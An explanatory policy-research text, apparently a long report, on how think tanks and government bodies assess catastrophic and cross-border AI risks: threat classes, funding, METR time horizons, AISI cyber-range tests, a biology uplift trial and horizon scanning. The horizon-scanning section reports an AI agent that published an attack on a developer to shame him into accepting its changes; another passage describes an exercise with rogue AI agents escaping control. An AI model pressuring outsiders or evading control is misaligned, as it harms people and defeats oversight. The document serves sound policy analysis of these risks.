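# How research organisations analyse catastrophic and cross-border AI risks for governments

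## What does this analysis study, who does it and who pays?

The analysis of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a branch of policy research. Researchers in think tanks, universities and government offices study how advanced AI systems could cause harm on the scale of a major disaster or worse, and they advise governments on how to prepare. Many of their methods come from defence planning and disaster management.

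In each of three table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a cabinet responding to large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, criminals mounted the attacks using FlowGPT, a fictional, government-backed frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials had no agreed test for when the attacks stopped being routine work for the cyber agencies and became a national crisis. Deciding what kind of event they faced took time they needed for responding to it. They also could not check the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

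### What counts as a catastrophe

Analysts have no common threshold for a catastrophe either. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) set the minimum at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They consider this consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and with California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the developers of frontier models. They also define a catastrophe as an exceptionally destructive event with lasting effects on many people over a wide area. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, addresses risks "at a global scale" but gives no number.

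These definitions cover different events. Suppose criminals use an AI system to lock the computers of one city's hospitals for a week, and forty patients die. The attack passes the numerical floor but fails the verbal definition, because the harm stays in one city and ends within days. A software worm that kills no one but costs companies five billion dollars passes the numerical floor on money alone. The choice of definition also affects what evidence an analyst can use. Analysts have records of past cyberattacks that cost billions, but there has been no global AI catastrophe to study. A figure for "the probability of an AI catastrophe" therefore means little without its threshold. Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons, each use a different one.

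A risk is cross-border when its cause, spread, harm or remedy lies in more than one state. A pandemic is cross-border because it spreads between countries. An AI-enabled cyberattack may be cross-border in several ways. For example, criminals in one country could use a model trained by a company in another to shut down hospital computer systems in a third, and only people in the company's country could cut off access to the model. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) argued on these grounds that the United Kingdom could not protect its population alone.

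Governments may also depend on foreign companies for remedies. The AI company Anthropic built a model, Mythos Preview, that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the company at first limited access to a consortium of organisations that maintain critical software, so that defenders could repair the flaws early, and in June 2026 it gave access to 150 more organisations in fifteen countries. A government elsewhere whose power companies lack access has to wait for a foreign firm to decide whether to grant it.

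Here, preparedness means the plans, powers, people and equipment that a government holds before a crisis so that it can respond. Prevention means lowering the chance that the crisis happens. Authors do not always separate the two. Zhang and colleagues use "emergency preparedness" for measures that make a catastrophe less likely, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes. By the definitions used here, those measures are prevention. They focus less on preparedness, which in their comparison is the fire escape that limits losses once a building burns. China's Emergency Response Law, which they build on, puts both prevention and preparedness in the first of its four phases, ahead of monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The distinction affects who has to act. Under Zhang and colleagues' proposal, AI developers have much of the responsibility, because they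 commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model crosses a set threshold. The state is responsible for emergency powers and response plans.

### Four classes of threat

Most of this work deals with four ways in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

The worry about AI-assisted biological weapons is that a model could give someone with modest training the help they need to make and release a dangerous pathogen. A pathogen could also escape by accident. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, based on a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes accidentally and causes a global pandemic.

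Of these risks, AI-enabled cyberattacks are the closest to what already happens. FAS describes how AI tools speed up an intrusion, from scouting a target to writing the code that breaks in, and so reduce the time, money and skill an attacker needs. A gang that could once study only one electricity company at a time might probe hundreds, and a failure at one could spread through the grid.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very hard or impossible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The example also shows how far the classes overlap, because people defending a network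 may at first struggle to tell a rogue agent from a criminal using a good model. The government's options differ, however, since with a rogue agent there may be nobody to arrest or negotiate with.

Concentration of power here means a small group using AI to gain or keep power that no one else can check. For example, a leader who wants to cancel an election has until now needed soldiers, police and civil servants to go along with it, and some of them might refuse. If AI systems can do enough of their work, he can go ahead without them.

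Official lists give less attention to this last class. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of human behaviour. They summarise the California law as covering weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. Neither list mentions concentration of power. A likely reason is that the government that would have to write the plan could itself be the threat.

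### Risks with and without usable probabilities

Few AI risks have a historical record like the decades of river data that engineers use to calculate the chance of a flood, but analysts can sometimes construct an estimate. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, includes an estimate by Luca Righetti of how uplift could change the risk of bioterrorism. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have used. Righetti estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He based this on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency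 of comparable events.

That is a change from about once in 670 years to once in a hundred. The study equates it with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so nearly all of the expected harm comes from rare, very large epidemics. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and arrived at similar middle estimates, but all were highly uncertain. The result assumes an uplift of ten points, and someone still has to find out the actual uplift, which could be as low as one point or as high as thirty.

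Where even this is impossible, analysts speak of deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on how actions lead to outcomes. The standard example is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that no forecaster has a track record on an event that has never happened. They also cite two surveys of AI researchers, held a year apart, in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved thirteen years closer, to 2047. The paper discloses that language models drafted most of it, and that the human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. It advises using forecasts to choose which futures to plan for and no longer arguing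 about exact odds. Defence planners already prepare in this way for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. FAS similarly recommends policies that perform tolerably across several futures, with their assumptions written down.

The advice to prepare for whatever is plausible and serious is sound but incomplete, because very many risks fit that description and a finance ministry has to rank them. Officials tend to fall back on rough probabilities to do this, whether or not anyone writes them down.

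### Who does the work

Policy institutes produce a large share of this analysis. RAND, an American nonprofit that works mainly for government agencies, runs exercises like those above and publishes what it learns. GovAI builds threat models and advises on regulation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, worked with a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, on the 2023 paper by Janjeva and colleagues. That paper sorts risks by the stage of an AI system's life at which they arise (design and testing, first use, long-term spread through society) and proposes measures for each. One measure is to set "red lines" in critical infrastructure, such as power supply, where autonomous agents should not operate at all. Chatham House in London and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in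 Canada have a background in international affairs and are more likely to ask which agreement or institution could manage a risk that no single state can.

Inside government, science offices such as the UK Government Office for Science advise ministers and prepare scenarios of how a technology might develop. AI security institutes test frontier models themselves, which few other public bodies can do. The UK AI Security Institute found, for instance, that Mythos Preview solved expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, hacking puzzles in which contestants must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Academic groups supply much of the comparative and conceptual work. In a typical paper, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at universities in China, Britain and the United States, compare Chinese rules with European and American ones to find what they share.

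Different types of organisation often work together. RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed the FlowGPT exercises together and based them on the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by a large international group of experts.

### From evidence to decision

The work tends to follow the same order whoever does it, and cyberattack is the easiest example to follow. Analysts start with evidence, such as the test results on Mythos Preview. These results show what a model can do in a laboratory, but not who would use it against whom. For that, analysts need a threat model, which sets out the steps from an actor or a fault to a harm. FAS uses a formula common in national security, in which risk depends on threat (who might act, and with what means), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (how far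 the damage spreads and how long it lasts). This lets a government work on each part separately. For example, it may not be able to keep a criminal group away from a published model, but still be able to repair the hospital network that the group would attack, or keep enough spare capacity for patients to go elsewhere.

A scenario, such as FlowGPT, then gives the threat model a date, a place and named institutions. It is a coherent account of one possible future, not a prediction, and planners use it to test their arrangements. Analysts then use the scenario to develop options, which are specific things a government could do. Shamir and colleagues list several that the officials wanted, including escalation thresholds (conditions, agreed in advance, that move an incident to a higher level of response) and a review of how exposed critical infrastructure is to AI-enabled attack. Finally, ministers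 rather than analysts make the decision. Sarma and colleagues observe that two people who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because they have different budgets, legal powers and tolerance for risk. To make decisions about cyberattack more orderly, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, want governments to settle on a framework now, while the exact capabilities and timing remain unknown.

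The first step in the chain is the weakest. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that governments and researchers have spent three years measuring what models could do before release, but have built far less for sharing reports across borders on how attackers use AI and with what effect. It thinks policymakers can now assume that attackers use AI, and need to know how much it adds. The step from forecast to policy option is also weak. Sarma and colleagues note that a minister who learns that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether any particular measure would change that figure. They think this is one reason governments make so little use of forecasts. FAS suggests that officials ask anyone who brings them a proposal what evidence would change that person's mind, and whether it will arrive in time to act.

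### Who pays

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year. Its figures add up to about 71 percent from US federal agencies, about 19 percent from contributions and foundations together, and less than 1 percent from private companies. These shares cover all of RAND's work, and its AI work has a different mix of funding. The AGI report by Sarma and colleagues had no client; RAND paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts.

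Much of the philanthropic money in this field comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift to RAND of $10.5 million in October 2023, under the funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The funder gave a further $5.5 million for technology policy training and a research fund, and $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had discretion over all three gifts.

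GovAI depends far more on philanthropic money. It spent $11.9 million in 2025 and names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and individual donors as funders. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records a $2.8 million grant made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The grant equals almost a quarter of GovAI's 2025 spending.

Critics argue that this money tilts the agenda towards extreme risks. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from the funder Open Philanthropy, describes grants meant to raise the odds that "transformative" AI brings lasting and broad benefit, by training people for the field and advising governments. FAS lists three main views of the technology, one of which is that current AI is overrated and its dangers overstated. Someone who holds that view will think the field's main backers decided the question before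 the research began. This suspicion gets some support from 2024 material by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which names effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most important, neglected and solvable problems, among the centre's intellectual inspirations.

Janjeva and colleagues made a related complaint about industry in 2023, warning that while experts disagreed, the loudest voices, often from companies, would shape policy around their own commercial or ideological interests. Companies can also fund the evidence itself. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its own model's results.

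The organisations have rules meant to limit funders' influence and conflicts of interest. RAND publishes its list of funders, puts its research through peer review, requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest and says that clients and donors have no influence over findings. GovAI said, in an undated statement from before it became independent, that it took no donations from for-profit organisations and that staff must withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names all its donors every year, according to its *Tipping the Scales* (2025). The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) started with money from two foundations and refuses primary funding from governments or corporations.

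These rules protect findings, but the criticism is mostly about which questions get asked, and the rules do much less about that. RAND says that philanthropic support lets it take on questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. That is a good reason to accept the money, but it also confirms that the money changes what RAND studies. Government contracts steer research too, and a question may be worth answering even if an interested funder chose it. Nothing in the funding records shows that a donor altered a result.

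Personal ties are harder to see than financial ones. In 2025 GovAI advised frontier AI companies on their safety rules while one of its directors, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU code that applies to such companies. Its former fellows went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Senate. GovAI discloses all of this. A government that wants expert advice on frontier models will find few people without such ties.

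## How does a technical finding become a claim an official can use?

Officials who cannot find an adviser without ties to the AI companies can still check what their advisers' evidence supports. Much of that evidence is test results, such as how often a model broke into a simulated network. Before a minister can act on a result, someone has to put it into a plain sentence, and they can easily overstate what the test showed.

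Six questions help to prevent this. What did the researchers measure? Under what conditions did they measure it? Which step in a threat model does the result bear on? What does the AI system add to what people can already do? How confident can one be in the result? Which decision does the result affect?

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in a virology exam. The exam tests knowledge on paper, which is only one part of a threat model for a biological attack. Other parts include getting materials and growing a virus. A student with a textbook could also answer many of the same questions. The result might justify paying for a laboratory trial, but a health ministry could not use it to decide how many vaccine doses to buy.

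### METR's time horizon

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, and the model may finish much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to work through tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

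p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the point where p(t) = 0.8, so it is always shorter than *h*.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. In April 2026 the best reported 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, an eighth as long. An official who sees only the first figure may think the model can do a day and a half of work alone, but someone who needs the work to be right four times out of five would give it much shorter tasks.

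Which reliability level matters depends on the decision. A criminal who can retry for a few dollars may accept 50%. A benefits office that wants an agent to rewrite its payment software needs high reliability, and even 80% is probably too low. METR gives no 99% time horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but this does not mean it had an even chance of success on every task of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

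The twelve-hour figure is also very imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks hard enough to find its upper limit. METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. The older, lower estimates look more reliable. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the old intervals.

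The UK Government Office for Science included the figure in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a document for policymakers. It reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The passage keeps three caveats: the tasks are in software engineering, the success rate is around 50%, and the result does not imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work. It leaves out the interval and the 80% horizon, so a careful reader would know that the number applies narrowly but not how uncertain it is.

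The estimated speed also depends on the start date. Lee dates a four-minute horizon to GPT-4, released in March 2023. Both that date and March 2024 can be right if the best score hardly moved in between. Going from four minutes to twelve hours takes about seven and a half doublings, or one every three months from March 2024 and one nearly every five months from March 2023. The original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

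Critics think the measure is a weaker guide to real work than its fame suggests. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as something a new employee could do in two hours, because the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

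Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could do with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his comparison may not hold for every leading company.

METR has since tried to test models on less tidy work. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at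 scoring philosophical arguments.

An official could use a claim such as this: "The best model METR had measured by February 2026 succeeded about half the time on well-specified software tasks that take a skilled newcomer about twelve hours, though the true figure could be as low as five hours." The claim is relevant to the stages of a cyberattack or a loss of control in which a system has to sustain technical work without help. It supports reviewing plans more often than a government would for a slower technology, but it does not support a forecast of how many accountants will lose their jobs.

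### The simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to gain control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

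A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 60% for the April result and 31% to 83% for the May result, so chance alone could explain the rise. A second network, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement, because the April version could not complete it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

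A 30% success rate can understate the risk, because an attacker can try more than once. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. That assumes nobody notices the failures. In The Last Ones nobody could have noticed, because the network had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. The models also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get.

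AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to them. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In a threat model, this result applies to the stage after a break-in.

The UK government acted within those limits. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* describes the government's advice to adopt Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic protections. That advice makes sense for a weakly defended company whether or not AI can get past strong defences. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, went further and told businesses to plan for models to become rapidly more capable over the next year, as Computer Weekly reported. Her advice depends on the trend continuing, so the April result alone could not support it.

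In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder network, Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released that year to solve the network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts.

| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted route to takeover | Yes | No |
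| Defensive software | None | Automated protection on each computer, plus other controls |
| Staff or AI systems responding to the attack | None | None |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Closer to the protected systems than AISI intended, without login details |
| Best result | 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview, May 2026) | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Twelve successes out of twelve are still compatible with a true success rate of about three in four, but the test conditions matter more here than the sample size. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further gaps between Zero Energy and a real network. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The network had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on to manage logins. AISI had also disabled the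 models' safeguards. But some of its choices made the test harder than real life. Many companies have weaker controls than Zero Energy, and a criminal could spend more money or steer the model by hand. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described its findings as a floor for what the models could do.

AISI and the private testing company Irregular appear to have reached different results on GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two Astra models, but they used the word "hardened" for different targets. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. In AISI's test, the model solved a "hardened" network in every completed run. An official who hears that AI can or cannot beat hardened systems should ask what hardening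 the tested systems had.

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so neither the April test nor the December one shows how much AI adds for an attacker who already has skills and tools. It found that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, money would stop few attackers who could get such a model without its safeguards.

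The next step is therefore to establish who has access to a capability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treated the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps of spring 2026.

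In December, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, left out that warning. He cited a lag of four to six months and said that open models would likely match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. He may have had newer data, and "likely" is a fair word for an estimate, but the forecast assumes that the old lag still holds after the new jumps.

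Haigh said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He therefore said organisations should treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A company can follow this advice without knowing the exact success rate, because reviewing an old analysis is worthwhile at any plausible rate.

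### The laboratory trial

Most results on AI and biology come from written tests, which leave out the hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial, held in the summer of 2025, that tried to measure that work directly. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic code.

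The comparison with the internet matters because it measures uplift. On the main outcome, completing the core sequence of tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

A standard calculation from these counts puts the effect of AI on the completion rate between a fall of about ten percentage points and a rise of about seven. AI could have cut the rate to roughly a quarter of its level without AI, or nearly tripled it. With so few people finishing, a trial of this size would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised completion from 6.6% to around 22%. The result therefore rules out a very large effect under these conditions, but it does not show that AI had no effect.

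Other outcomes slightly suggest that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture (growing living cells outside the body), 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran that analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they chose in advance.

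An official can say that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase the share of novices who finished the work in this trial. The trial does not support the much broader claim that "AI gives no help with biological weapons". It tested beginners over a fixed period, used models that companies have since replaced, and covered only the laboratory step in the threat model. The result may not hold for a trained biologist using a 2026 model.

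The trial is also relevant to Luca Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism risk, which assumed an uplift of ten percentage points among science and engineering graduates. Ten points is just outside the trial's interval for beginners using mid-2025 models. This is a reason to prefer lower values for those models, but the trial doesn't show how much newer models could help graduates.

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sounds more alarming. It presents AISI's finding that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Both findings can be true, because a model may help someone through a single procedure without helping them finish the whole sequence, where one failure is enough to stop them.

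Some decisions hardly depend on which finding carries over to newer models. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, hinders attackers whether they learned from a textbook or from AI. The case for a rule that applies only to AI models above a certain level of biological capability depends much more on uplift, so a government considering such a rule has good reason to pay for a larger trial with current models.

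### How the International AI Safety Report presents evidence

A minister cannot read every test result this closely, and different countries' advisers may choose different results. The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a common summary. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the UK government provides its secretariat. AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024.

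More than a hundred experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which appeared in February. A panel nominated by more than thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD commented on drafts, but the independent writers had the final say over the content. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That binds governments more closely to the findings, but it takes longer, and AI test results can go out of date within months.

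The writers review published research and say where it is thin or researchers disagree. They also distinguish between finding a danger and being unable to rule one out. For example, they write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

GO-Science wrote that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025 and "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse", citing a press release from Anthropic. When Anthropic placed stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, it said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold but could not rule it out. If GO-Science was referring to this statement, it reported a precaution as a finding.

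The report makes no policy recommendations. It is meant to give governments a shared account of the science, which they can accept even if they want different laws. Recommendations would also require judgements that scientific evidence cannot settle, such as how much economic growth a country should give up to lower the risk of a pandemic. AISI's own trends report makes no recommendations either. Leaving them out protects the writers from accusations of lobbying, but officials must then work out for themselves how the findings bear on their decisions, which a government with few specialists may find the harder part of the work.

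### The evidence dilemma

Officials then face a choice that the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts before the evidence is clear, its measures may prove needless or ineffective, but the harm may arrive first if it waits. AI makes the choice harder because models change faster than researchers can study them. The laboratory trial took place in mid-2025, and newer models were in use by the time its results appeared in 2026.

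Suppose a health service could spend £20 million on backup systems that would halve the damage from a cyberattack costing £2 billion. The systems would save £1 billion if the attack came, so they are worth buying if its probability is above 2%. Officials only need to judge whether the probability is above or below 2%, not estimate it precisely.

Waiting is better when new evidence could change the decision and would arrive early enough to install the systems before the attack. It is worse when the harm cannot be undone. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after a bad test result, but no one can recall every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Evidence that arrives a month after an open-weight model's release is therefore too late to inform the decision on whether to release it.

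Early measures can also be irreversible in practice. A licensing scheme acquires staff, established habits and companies that profit from it, and a legislature may not return to the subject for years. A mistaken measure can therefore cost more than its initial budget.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers disagree about which of these errors governments should fear more. Bommasani, Arora, Choi and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that scientific understanding of the risks should guide regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) responded to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

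Both sides agree that policy needs evidence. Casper and colleagues call the value of evidence irreplaceable, but they object to requiring regulators to meet a high standard of proof before they may act at all.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that current knowledge is limited and that researchers should concentrate on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond existing technology such as web search. The laboratory trial applied this principle by giving both groups internet access. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed because companies control access to their models and choose what to disclose. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and many of them have financial ties to the industry. A lack of published evidence may therefore reflect a lack of research, and a regulator who takes it as a sign of safety will neglect the risks that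 are hardest to study.

This reply is persuasive about new and diffuse harms, but less so about cyberattacks, where a public body with access to unreleased models has published alarming results within weeks of testing.

The two sides also weigh the consequences of error differently. Bommasani and colleagues argue that rules based on a poor understanding of a risk may fail to reduce it while holding back useful technology. Casper and colleagues point to tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. Those cases show that companies can misuse the demand for evidence, but they are weaker evidence of how often early regulation would be right, since the two harms are famous because they proved real. A fair test would also count feared technologies that turned out to be relatively safe, which neither side does.

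The two sides differ less in their proposals. Bommasani and colleagues want more transparency, monitoring of harms after release, and a plan made in advance that links possible findings to policy responses. Their later article, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), calls for policies that produce evidence, including legal protection for outside researchers who test models. Casper and colleagues list fifteen regulatory goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They argue that governments should pursue these goals first because doing so helps show what further rules are needed.

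There is still disagreement about who has to prove what in the meantime. Under a strict evidence standard, a company may release a model until regulators can show that it is dangerous. Casper and colleagues would put more of the burden on the company, which would have to assess its model and open it to inspection before anyone has proved harm. Their approach has a drawback too, since even a duty to register requires officials to decide which models it covers before they know which are dangerous.

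Deciding in advance how to respond to particular findings would narrow the disagreement, but only if the response can start in time. Suppose a government had decided to write new security rules for hospitals once a model solved a network like Zero Energy. AISI's experts did not expect a model to do this in 2026, but one did the first time they ran the test. If the rules take two years to pass, the government has to start drafting them on weaker evidence, such as the 3 attempts out of 10 in April.

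## How do analysts look for risks not yet on anyone's list?

Analysts look for unlisted risks through horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that are not yet on the policy agenda. This matters because a government can plan its response to a test result only if it knows which danger to test for. Some of the best-documented scans come from conservation and biotechnology, where researchers have repeated them and later checked how a few turned out.

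### Weak signals, trends and forecasts

Scanners look for weak signals, which *The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024), a guide for British officials, defines as early warning signs of change, "intuitively thought to be significant". Singapore's government set up a small unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures, after a financial crisis, the discovery of a terrorist network and the SARS epidemic each caught it by surprise, according to GovInsider's *Revealed*. The centre uses a more practical definition of weak signals. As Tse (2026) explains in *Honing Our Edge*, its staff collect recent events, often small or local, that give a clue to an important possible future. One of Tse's examples is an AI agent that published an attack on a software developer to shame him into accepting its changes to an open-source project.

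The agent later apologised, and the damage was small. The event is still worth recording because the agent tried to finish its task by pressuring an outsider, and an agent with better tools might do more harm this way.

A trend is a pattern that many observations already support, such as the rise in METR's time horizons. A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is. The Toolkit notes that most forecasting models project past data forward and assume that the system behind the data will keep working the same way. That assumption is reasonable for next winter's electricity demand, but less so for a technology that may change who can carry out a cyberattack. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, describe scanning as thinking about what might be around the corner and say it is "not prediction".

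Researchers often call other kinds of work horizon scanning. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, argues that many so-called horizon scans only gather near-term information about particular species, and that a survey of experts' favourite topics is not a scan either. Similarly, a cyber agency's count of this month's ransomware attacks is useful, but it will not reveal a kind of attack the agency has no category for.

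The official definition relies on intuition, so two analysts can disagree about whether an event is a signal, and neither can prove the other wrong until years later. This is a good reason to involve many people and follow a fixed procedure.

### How a scan works

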